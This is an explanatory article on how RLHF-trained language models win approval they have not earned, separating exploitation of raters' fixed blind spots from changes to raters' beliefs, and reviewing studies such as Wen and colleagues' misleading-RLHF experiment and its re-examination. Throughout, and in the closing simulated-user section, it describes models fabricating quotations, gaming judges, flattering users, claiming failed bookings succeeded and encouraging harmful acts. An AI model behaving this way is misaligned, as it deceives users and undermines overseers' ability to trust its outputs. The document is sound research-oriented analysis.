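# Measuring whether a trained model changed raters' beliefs or exploited fixed blind spots

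## Two ways a model can win approval it has not earned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers rely on it because many qualities of a good answer are easy to recognise but hard to write down as rules. But ratings reflect what looks good to the rater, so training on them can make answers look better without making them more correct. This can happen in two ways. The model may learn to exploit errors that raters already make, or contact with the model may change what raters believe and how strictly they judge. Approval rises in both cases, so approval figures alone do not show which has happened.

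### How ratings become a training signal

A rater is anyone whose judgment of a model's output helps to train or evaluate the model. Raters include paid contractors and ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the simplest form of RLHF, in which raters rank several possible outputs, developers use the rankings to build a reward model, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a second program that predicts human ratings, and it is used because training needs far more scores than people could supply.

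OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gives an idea of the scale. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt, and the rankings covered some 33,000 prompts. A reward model turns such rankings into a number r for each answer, usually on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

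P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises an answer's chance to about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that best predict the rankings people gave. The language model then generates answers and is trained towards those that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

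*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a human accepts it, and what score it earns in training. The training score can diverge from human judgment even when the humans judge well. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose poorer answers did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers on quality. Between otherwise similar answers, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings nonetheless favoured the "AI" version in 77% of similar pairs, because the rankings recorded which answer was better but not why. Further training raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to practically all of them. No rater in this experiment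 held a false belief or changed a standard. A rising reward-model score is therefore weak evidence about raters, and any study of them has to collect human verdicts on the finished model.

It also has to know which outputs are wrong. A gold label is the best available answer to whether an output is correct, from a source independent of the raters under study, such as a full set of tests for a computer program or the verdict of several careful readers with no time limit. Gold labels make it possible to split the approval rate, the share of outputs that raters accept, into two parts. If c is the share of outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and f the share of wrong outputs that they accept, then

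approval rate = c × t + (1 − c) × f

The last of these, f, is the false positive rate. In a hypothetical example, half the outputs are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so approval is 60%. If training raises f from 40% to 60% and changes nothing else, approval rises to 70%. A developer without gold labels would see a ten-point improvement, even though still only half the outputs are correct.

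### Finding an error and making one

A fixed blind spot is an error that raters already make on some kind of output before any contact with the trained model. Suppose a rater compares two answers about a museum's opening hours and prefers the one with a link, but doesn't click the link, which is dead. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a similar error among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, although they had been instructed that lying is not helpful. A model that learns to add plausible links gains approval from a habit raters already had, and a new rater with the same habit would approve too.

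Length may work the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that tired or inattentive raters fall back on the rule that longer is better, which the reward model learns and training then exploits. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users attach to chatbot replies. Users often gave hearts as a friendly way of closing a conversation, and when the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the chatbot began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

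Rater change is a shift in a rater's beliefs or standards that also shows in their ratings of items the model has not touched. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant program that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and could raise its score by getting the user into the habit of giving high ratings. The companion paper, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), adds the case of an assistant that gets its user dependent on addictive games, because a user who wants those games is easy to please. The user might have rejected these actions at first but later approves of them.

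Other researchers have drawn nearly the same distinction in different terms. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" only for improper influence on the process that produces the reward, which excludes gaming an unchanged reward function. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) notes that a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately either by getting better at prediction or by changing its users into people whose clicks are easier to predict.

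A "fixed" blind spot is a tendency that exists before raters encounter the model, which does not imply that their preferences are stable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose between texts and then secretly swapped their choices; 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. If people can fail to notice that a stated preference is not their own, then the wording of a question or the layout of a screen may change their verdicts without the model's influence. A change in a rater's verdicts between March and June is therefore poor evidence that the rater has changed, unless other raters who were not exposed to the model did the same tasks under the same conditions.

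### Is a fooled rater already a changed rater?

An obvious objection to this distinction is that a rater who accepts a wrong answer now falsely believes the answer is right. If that counts as a change of belief, then every false positive changes the rater's beliefs, including those caused by a fixed blind spot.

The premise is correct, but beliefs differ in how far they travel. Imagine a tenant asking a chatbot about a flat.

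- **A wrong verdict on one item.** The chatbot gives the wrong deadline for the return of a deposit, and the tenant accepts it. The tenant has a false belief about this deadline. Their way of judging the next answer is the same as it was.
- **A belief changed earlier in the same conversation.** An early reply states, wrongly, that a spoken promise overrides a written lease. Several turns later the chatbot says that the tenant may keep a dog, because the landlord agreed by phone. The tenant approves, and would have doubted the answer without the earlier reply.
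- **A change that lasts into other tasks.** A week later the same person rates a different program's answer about an office lease. The answer is right, and the person rejects it because it contradicts the rule about spoken promises.

Only the last of these cases clearly meets the definition of rater change, because the item had nothing to do with the first chatbot. The dog question is harder to classify. Researchers can test it by interrupting the conversation with an anchor item, an unchanged item that raters also judge at other times, and checking whether the verdict on it has moved. Even if it has, the shift may fade once the conversation ends. REALab, a simulated world for studying corrupted feedback, has a physical version of this difference between temporary and lasting changes. It stores a reward as the distance between two blocks. Pushing one block corrupts the reading only until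 the next score is written, while pushing the other, from which all readings are measured, corrupts every later reading.

### What different training set-ups can reward

Whether training pushes a model towards any of this depends on what the score is based on. In the InstructGPT set-up, the model receives one prompt and produces one answer, the reward model computes a score from that prompt and answer alone, and the episode ends. No person reads the answer at this stage, and later effects on people cannot change the score. A frozen reward model that scores single answers can therefore reward a wrong answer that looks right, but it cannot reward a lasting change in raters.

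In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. Their method trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. An agent trained this way gains nothing by setting up future approvals. It can still gain by making the overseer think well of the current step, so the method does not stop the overseer from misjudging a single item.

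Raters' beliefs can change even if the set-up does not reward the change. Answers selected for being convincing may also alter people's views, including those of raters who read them during evaluation. The frozen reward model would play no part in that change.

Language models have typically been trained on next-turn rewards, as *CollabLLM* (2025) notes. *CollabLLM* instead rewards a reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) goes further and collects one preference between two complete conversations. Both methods are sensible, because a clarifying question may look unhelpful until one sees what it led to. But they also reward an early reply that plants a false belief, if the belief wins approval at the end.

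*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example of this. Bob does not want conspiracy content, and the first time the system shows it to him, he rates the action at −100. Seeing it changes him, and he rates each later showing at +100. His ratings sum to −100 over one step and 0 over two, but the sum is positive from three steps onwards, so a system that maximises it over three or more steps does best by converting him. Longer horizons do not always make things worse. Clickbait gets approval immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that counts later ratings has a reason to avoid it.

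Much of this training now uses simulated people. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent on complete conversations with a frozen user simulator. The simulator begins every conversation in the same state, so the agent cannot change it lastingly. The simulated user could still change within a conversation, because it responds to everything said so far.

Freezing the reward model also gives only partial protection in a long conversation, so the clean result for frozen reward models applies only to single answers. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained over many turns against a fixed model of what a patient, Charlie, wanted at the beginning. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the training rewards replies that keep him thinking that way, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In other cases, the fixed score is highest in situations that a person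 can reach only by changing.

A lasting change in raters' beliefs can earn a model reward when the same people label in more than one round. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper notes that developers can repeatedly collect comparisons on the latest model and fit a new reward model to them. Anthropic did so roughly every week for about five weeks. At one stage, around 20 prolific crowdworkers had supplied some 80% of its data, and the company kept working with a selected group of them throughout the project. If such a rater picked up the false rule about leases in the first week, the rater would rank answers that follow it above answers that do not in the second. The new reward model would learn that preference, and the next round of training would produce more such answers. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, whose researchers thought the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved,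 but using the same raters across rounds makes it possible. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop of this kind with simulated users.

Whether a model gains from making raters more lenient also depends on the form of the rating. A rater who becomes more lenient towards everything adds the same amount to r(A) and r(B), so comparisons don't reward general leniency, but they still reward a new belief that favours one kind of answer. With thumbs-up ratings, leniency raises the whole model's approval rate, and this is rewarded once developers choose between versions of a model on that rate. Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in simulation. They took short-sighted recommenders and added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best, and users' interests drifted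 earlier, faster and further. Companies do compare versions on live reactions. In Meta's test, the version trained hardest on hearts received 28% more of them, but that figure would be the same whether users liked the replies better or had become more willing to give hearts.

### A comparison that separates the two

The basic experiment needs wrong outputs from the model before and after the training being studied, and two groups of raters. Fresh raters have not seen the trained model's outputs before the experiment, while exposed raters have already judged its outputs or talked with it. The false positive rates below are invented for illustration.

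| | Fresh raters | Exposed raters |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's wrong outputs | 40% | 48% |
| New model's wrong outputs | 60% | 72% |

A developer who tested the old model on newcomers, trained it, and then tested the new model on the people who had worked with it would see the false positive rate go from 40% to 72%, a rise of 32 points. Adding and subtracting the rate for fresh raters on new outputs splits the rise in two:

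total rise = (new, fresh − old, fresh) + (new, exposed − new, fresh)

32 = (60 − 40) + (72 − 60) = 20 + 12

The 20 points are the rise among fresh raters, who had no history with the model, so the new outputs must be exploiting weaknesses these raters already had. The 12 points are the rise from exposure on the new outputs. Exposed raters also accept 8 points more of the old model's errors (48 − 40), and since training never altered those outputs, that shift must be in the raters. The other 4 of the 12 points are an interaction, an effect of exposure that appears only on the new outputs. They could reflect trust in a familiar style, or beliefs that happen to bear on what the new model gets wrong, but the table doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

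The split depends on which change is counted first. Changing the raters first and the outputs second would attribute 8 points to exposure and 24 to the outputs, because the interaction is included with whichever change comes last. Economists face the same problem when they break down a pay gap between two groups. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) presents a form of the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition that reports the interaction as a separate third part, and *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) warns that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. Starting from fresh raters makes sense here because a fixed blind spot is, by definition, one that people have before exposure. A study should still report all four cells.

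Exposure can also help raters catch errors. If exposed raters accepted only 50% of the new model's errors, the total rise would be 10 points, with 20 from blind spots and −10 from experience. A team that looked only at the total would underestimate how misleading the new outputs are to people without that exposure. Practice at the task could produce the same improvement without any influence from the model, so both groups need equal practice. The table also suits single answers better than conversations. A fresh rater who talks with the new model for an hour has been exposed to it by the end, so any change in belief during the conversation would be wrongly counted in the 20 points from blind spots.

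### Why the difference matters

The two problems have different remedies. If the model exploits a fixed blind spot, such as raters not opening links, the fault is in how raters check answers, and better checking may fix it. A developer can require raters to open the links, give them more time, or hire people who know the subject.

When a model changes its raters' standards, those raters become less reliable for checking its outputs. They will confirm one another's verdicts, so high agreement between them is not reassuring, and a spot check by the same team will pass the outputs it has learned to accept. Uesato and colleagues propose that the system take one action, ask for feedback on another drawn independently, and learn only from that feedback, so that an action is not rewarded for swaying the rater. Their guarantee assumes that the influence shifts feedback on every action by the same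 amount, which would not hold if the rater's new belief favoured one kind of answer. Retraining the reward model on new ratings, the natural fix for a faulty one, may not help because, as Carroll and colleagues argue, a person whose preferences have already shifted may express the shifted preferences again.

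## Human approval checked against known answers

Gold labels can show that raters accept more wrong outputs after training, but not whether the outputs or the raters changed. An automated grader with frozen weights removes this ambiguity because the grader cannot change. If it accepts more errors late in training than early on, the model is producing errors that the grader would have accepted from the start.

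### Graders with no beliefs to change

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

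They measured how far training had moved the model, d, as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the system writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most. There the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where α is the gain per unit of distance at the outset and β is the rate at which exploitation eats into it. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β it is back where it started. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of d inside the bracket. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation before the true score turned down.

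Gao and colleagues also calculated what a developer gains by refitting the proxy on new labels k times during training. Under simplifying assumptions, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. Their gold model labels every round by the same standard, so the formula would overstate the benefit if human raters' standards had shifted between rounds. The set-up also treats the gold model's scores as true by definition, so it leaves out that model's own mistakes. The researchers named this as their main limitation, giving the example of labellers who choose an option that only appears to match what they want.

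An experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case of a fallible rater. The team trained a model on medical and science questions, each with a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. A second language model, the verifier, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share it credited. For each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers on the same rubrics but played no part in training.

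Before training began, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it wrongly credited 10% of all criteria in medicine and 20% in science. The researchers then checked the model every 25 training steps. At each check, they took the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited at the previous check, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

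| Verifier used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The levels in this table are hard to interpret because newly credited criteria will contain many errors even if the model exploits nothing. A criterion can change from "not met" to "met" because the answer improved or because the verifier made an error, so a verifier that wrongly credits a tenth of all medical criteria can be wrong about 39% of the newly credited ones. The rise in the share of errors is also hard to interpret. Once a model stops improving, fewer of its new credits are deserved, so the share of errors goes up even if their number does not.

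Two other results make exploitation the better explanation for the weak verifier. The reward it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate test with rubrics written by doctors, the medical model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

The mix of errors also barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found three types of error, about equally common. The verifier accepted part of a compound requirement, inferred something the answer never stated, or accepted an answer that only matched the general topic. The weak verifier made the same kinds of mistake as the strong one, about seven times as often. This is what one would expect if the grader's blind spots were fixed and the model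 ran into them more often as training went on.

The strong verifier's figures are less certain. GPT-OSS-120B matched human experts about as well as the panel members did, and all of them scored around 80 on a 100-point measure of agreement. If the panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B credits, that comparison gives little reason to side with the panel.

A blind spot does no harm in training unless the model produces answers that exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures exploitation as the rise since the first training step, so a judge's initial errors do not count as hacking. In one of its runs, answers of the exploitable kind appeared only 5 times in 76,800 samples, and the model never learned the exploit.

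Different graders can also share a blind spot. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems against a language-model judge that had no answer key. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The resulting errors also fooled judges from other model families. Even when Zhou required judges from three families to agree, 55% of these errors passed.

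Shared errors are a problem for any study that uses one language model to check another. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses GPT-OSS-120B as its gold standard, the same model that Mahmoud's team treated as a verifier in need of checking. GPT-OSS-120B gave low scores to models trained against simple judges, but high scores to models trained against judges that reason before scoring, after a long slow start and then a rapid rise. Comparing the two judges' scores can't show whether these models' answers improved or the models found an error that both judges make.

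### The experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues applied the same logic to people. They chose two tasks with known answers and trained models of about 7 billion parameters on each. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model receives a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), picks one of two answers and argues for it. In APPS, a collection of programming problems, it writes a Python program. The distinction between true, human and training reward took this form:

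| | Reading (QuALITY) | Programming (APPS) |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | Matches the answer chosen by 3–5 readers with no time limit | Passes every unit test, 34 on average |
| Human reward | Verdict of one of 35 raters within 3 minutes | Verdict of one of 10 raters within 10 minutes |
| Training reward | Score from one of two reward models | Passes the two easiest unit tests |

One of the reading reward models was task-specific, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other was general, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot, they noticed that raters usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed two simple tests. Passing these tests predicted human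 verdicts better than true correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.49), and nearly as well as one person's verdict predicted another's (0.63).

The raters were competent and had reasons to be careful. Those in the reading group were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering. The team initially hired 45 people for the reading group and 20 programmers, gave each person ten practice items, and dismissed those who agreed blindly with the model, cheated or were careless. Raters who hadn't been screened this way might well have done worse.

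Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on the reading task and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programming, a rater who claimed to be certain earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, one who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and one who answered "unsure" earned $2. These rates discouraged raters from expressing doubt so strongly that they distorted the confidence ratings. A rater with no idea whether a program worked would average $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the ratings as probabilities. They counted anything above 50% as acceptance, so "unsure" counted as rejection.

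For each task, the raters judged outputs from the initial and trained models on 250 questions, without knowing which model produced each output. No rater saw the same question twice.

The researchers calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Otherwise, the rate could rise simply because training corrected the errors that raters catch most easily. Suppose the initial model makes 60 obvious errors, of which raters accept 20%, and 40 subtle ones, of which they accept 70%. The false positive rate is 40%. If training corrects half of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 49%, although no wrong answer has become more convincing. Using the same failed questions works especially well for the reading task, because each question has only two options and both models must be arguing for the same wrong answer. It works less well for the programming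 task, where two wrong programs can fail in quite different ways.

| Task and training reward | Approval | False positive rate | Raters' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. On the reading task, raters who judged the model trained on the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

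With the general reward, approval of the reading answers rose by only 9.4 points, which understates the problem because false positives rose by 23.5 points. About half of the answers were wrong both before and after training, so the rise in false positives alone should have added almost 12 points to approval. The approval and false-positive figures come from differently weighted samples, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that raters did not simply become more generous to everything the trained model wrote.

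Most raters had higher error rates on the trained model's outputs (76% with the general reward, 71% with the task-specific reward and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people do not account for the result. Wen and colleagues tested whether the average change per rater was zero and obtained p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result, based on only ten people, is the least secure.

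The programmers didn't put less effort into evaluating the trained model's programs either. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The reading raters used their full three minutes for both models, but this is weaker evidence because the time limit would hide any difference in how long the two models' answers needed.

The raters' comments help explain why they approved wrong outputs. On the reading task, the initial model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model defended one answer throughout with invented or selective quotations. One rater accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because of statistics the model had made up. In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the initial model's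 tended to fail the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their tests.

### A model trained on the right answers

To test whether any reinforcement learning makes a model's mistakes harder to catch, whatever it rewards, the team trained comparison models on true correctness and had people judge them on 160 of the 250 questions. These models became more accurate, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, though the reading task result is harder to interpret. The comparison model's training had not rewarded good explanations, and its weak ones led many raters to choose "unsure". Because "unsure" counted as rejection, some of the model's lower false positive rate reflects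 raters' doubt rather than their ability to spot errors.

A control of this kind can also show when flat accuracy is uninformative about the judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes two small models whose accuracy did not improve when a language-model judge supplied the reward. One answer the judge accepted added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. When the researchers based the reward on the correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judge's reward had limited its improvement. The smaller model showed no detectable gain even with the correct answers, so its flat accuracy under the judge was not evidence against the judge.

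### What the comparison can identify

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the raters for the reading task had not supplied the ratings behind either reward model. The trained model had learned to score well on a reward model built from other people's judgments, and what it learned also won these raters' approval. This points to a blind spot that many people share. The programming result is a weaker test for a shared blind spot because the researchers had modelled the reward on how their own raters checked programs.

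The same people judged both models, so a general change in their standards would not produce the gap either. A rater who grew more lenient over the afternoon would have accepted more wrong answers from both. The experiment compares old outputs with new ones but has no separate group of exposed raters, so it covers only part of the two-by-two comparison of old and new outputs with fresh and exposed raters.

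The study cannot show whether the outputs changed the raters, because nobody recorded which answer raters favoured before they read the model's argument, and raters did not judge any anchor items. Some of those who accepted a wrong answer may have been persuaded of it, while others may have leaned towards it from the start. The lack of evidence for rater change in this study therefore does not indicate how common such change is.

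### What the order of the verdicts could reveal

The raters spent long enough with the models that their judgments could have changed. Ten people judging 250 programs from each of two models must assess 50 each on average, which takes more than seven hours at around nine minutes per program. If the researchers kept the order of the verdicts, a reanalysis could test for change over that time.

Take only the wrong outputs. Let T be 1 if an output came from the trained model and 0 if it came from the initial one, let k be its place in the rater's sequence, and let m be the number of trained-model outputs that the rater had already seen. One could then fit

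log-odds of acceptance = a + b·T + c·k + d·m + e·T·m

with a separate a for each rater. The coefficient b is the gap between the models before any exposure, and so estimates the effect of blind spots. Practice and tiredness would show up in c. A positive d would be a sign of rater change, because it applies to the initial model's errors too, and e is the interaction from the two-by-two comparison.

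For this to work, raters have to see outputs from different rounds of training in random order. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a pilot in which ten people judged solutions to mathematics problems over a month, starting with solutions from earlier rounds of training. A change in the verdicts could therefore have come from the solutions or from the people, and the researchers suspected that learning or fatigue had affected the data. The main study limited each person to four hours.

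Wen's team assigned questions at random, which helps with an analysis by order. But they first drew 200 questions on which the two models were both right or both wrong, and later added 50 on which only one was right, so the analysis would need to keep those sets apart.

A reanalysis would also have too little power to rule out a modest drift in raters' standards, though it could reveal a large one. If each output is equally likely to come from either model, most raters will have seen between 8 and 12 trained-model outputs after 20 trials, so their exposure will vary little. The cleanest alternative is to use only each rater's first few verdicts, made before they have seen many trained-model outputs. But with 35 raters and four verdicts each, half of them on wrong answers, there would be only about 35 verdicts on each model's errors. The difference between the two false positive rates would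 then have a margin of error of around 23 percentage points, about as large as the effect.

### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll were planning to build on this experiment when they noticed problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). The most serious ones concern the reading task. During training, the code cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. According to a GPT-4o comparison of the full and shortened stories, the shortened version did not contain enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases.

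The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. In most cases, then, neither model had enough information to determine the right answer, and the trained model could reliably raise its score only by arguing more convincingly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

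They then trained a model under better conditions. They used Llama 3.1, a newer model that can take in much longer texts, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and had the model reason before it answered. This time accuracy rose along with the training reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This is strong evidence that the original training set-up was a poor stand-in for ordinary RLHF, in which a developer would want both models to have the material they are working on. It is weaker evidence about which fault mattered. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the choice of model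 or the wording of the prompts, which the study did not test separately, must also have contributed to the exploitation.

Wen and colleagues report that the comparison model trained on true correctness became more accurate on the reading task. If its stories were cut in the same way, the shortened versions must still have contained useful information, such as clues in the wording of the options.

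The re-examination covers one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. Its team did not retrain with the task-specific reward, although that reward model was not given the story either. In programming, they found that the training code had cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's output to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense programs that raters found hard to read. They did not rerun that training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

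No human raters took part, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's errors were. A model can become more deceptive as it becomes more accurate, and this one's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, leaving 28% of its answers wrong. If people accepted 47% of the wrong answers at the start and 70% at the end, as in the original experiment, the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted would fall from 24% to 20%. Users would be misled less often, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch, which a curve of reward against accuracy cannot show.

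The original team replied that the flawed rewards were deliberate. They said they wanted to see what happens to human judgment when a model learns from poor supervision, and that they never prompted or trained the model to deceive anyone. They argued that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise. The team withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

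This last point has some merit, because at an ordinary reading speed a person can read perhaps a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. But raters, unlike the reward model, could search the passage for a quotation. Chandna and colleagues add that the paper never mentioned these choices, and that judges in the earlier study it drew on had other aids to make up for the missing text.

The dispute is mostly about how the misleading model was produced. The finding that raters accepted far more of its wrong answers than of the initial model's still holds, and it shows that a model can learn to exploit blind spots and that gold labels can expose this. After the re-examination, the reading results provide little evidence of how often standard RLHF produces such a model. The programming results provide stronger evidence, though they depend on ten raters.

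### What else can open or close the gap

Before attributing a gap between approval and correctness to raters' poor judgment, researchers have to rule out several other causes, including missing information. Without a document needed to check an answer, even an ideal rater can only guess, and will accept some wrong answers. Training can then raise the false positive rate by making wrong answers look better, but the remedy is to supply the document. Giving a second group of raters the relevant paragraph would show how much of the gap remains when raters have the evidence.

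Time limits have a similar effect. A false positive rate measured with a three-minute limit applies only to raters working under that limit. Dense or long outputs take longer to check, so a trained model may gain approval by producing outputs that raters can't finish checking in time. If the gap closes when raters have half an hour, the model was exploiting the time limit. If it persists, raters are missing something they had time to find. Both are blind spots under the conditions in which the raters actually work.

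The gold labels themselves may be wrong. Suppose that a share q of the outputs labelled wrong are in fact correct. If raters accept a fraction t of correct outputs and f of wrong ones, the false positive rate that researchers observe is

observed rate = (1 − q) × f + q × t

With f at 40%, t at 80% and q at 10%, the observed rate is 44%. If training teaches the model to give unusual but valid answers that the answer key does not recognise, and q rises to 30%, the observed rate rises to 52%, even though the raters are as good as before and the model has improved. Careful readers should re-check a sample of the supposed false positives, especially those that many raters accepted.

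All-or-nothing labels can mislead even when they are accurate. A program that fails one test in 34 and a program that fails them all both count as wrong, but people will accept the first more often. If training turns badly broken programs into nearly correct ones, false positives will rise along with quality. The examples that Wen and colleagues print only partly fit this pattern. In one pair, the trained model's wrong program passed 27% of the tests and the initial model's passed none, but in another, the initial model's program passed 58% and was still easier to reject. Reporting how badly each accepted output fails would separate near misses from well-disguised failures.

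Finally, a reference can accurately measure the wrong thing, in which case the gap may vanish while the outputs get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues found this with their strong verifier in medicine. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and very little penalised false statements.

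## Models trained on feedback from simulated users

Researchers usually have to guess why a human rater accepted a bad answer. With simulated users, they can set the reason in advance by specifying what each user wants and can see. Williams and colleagues used this control to study a chatbot trained over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. Their experiment shows how training can exploit tendencies users already have, but it cannot show lasting changes in users because the simulated users retain nothing between conversations.

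### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through safety training. In each round it talked with simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The next round began with the updated model.

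The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this kind of data because it needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each reply, not the rankings used in ordinary RLHF.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated roughly 128,000 opening situations on 28 topics, such as gambling, flight bookings and conservative politics. In most conversations, the chatbot replied only once or twice.

### Four settings and the failures they represent

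| Setting | What the simulation fixes | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Therapy-style chat | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Politics | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
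| Advice | The user is undecided, and enjoys the harmful act if they go through with it | To play down the risks, so that more users act |

The booking setting contains a fixed blind spot. The rating model's instructions say that the user dislikes errors, so it gives honest reports of failure low ratings and false confirmations high ones. In one example, the restaurant's reservation system is down, and the trained chatbot tells a couple that it has booked their anniversary table. Any user who can't see the error message could believe this, and showing them the message would correct the belief.

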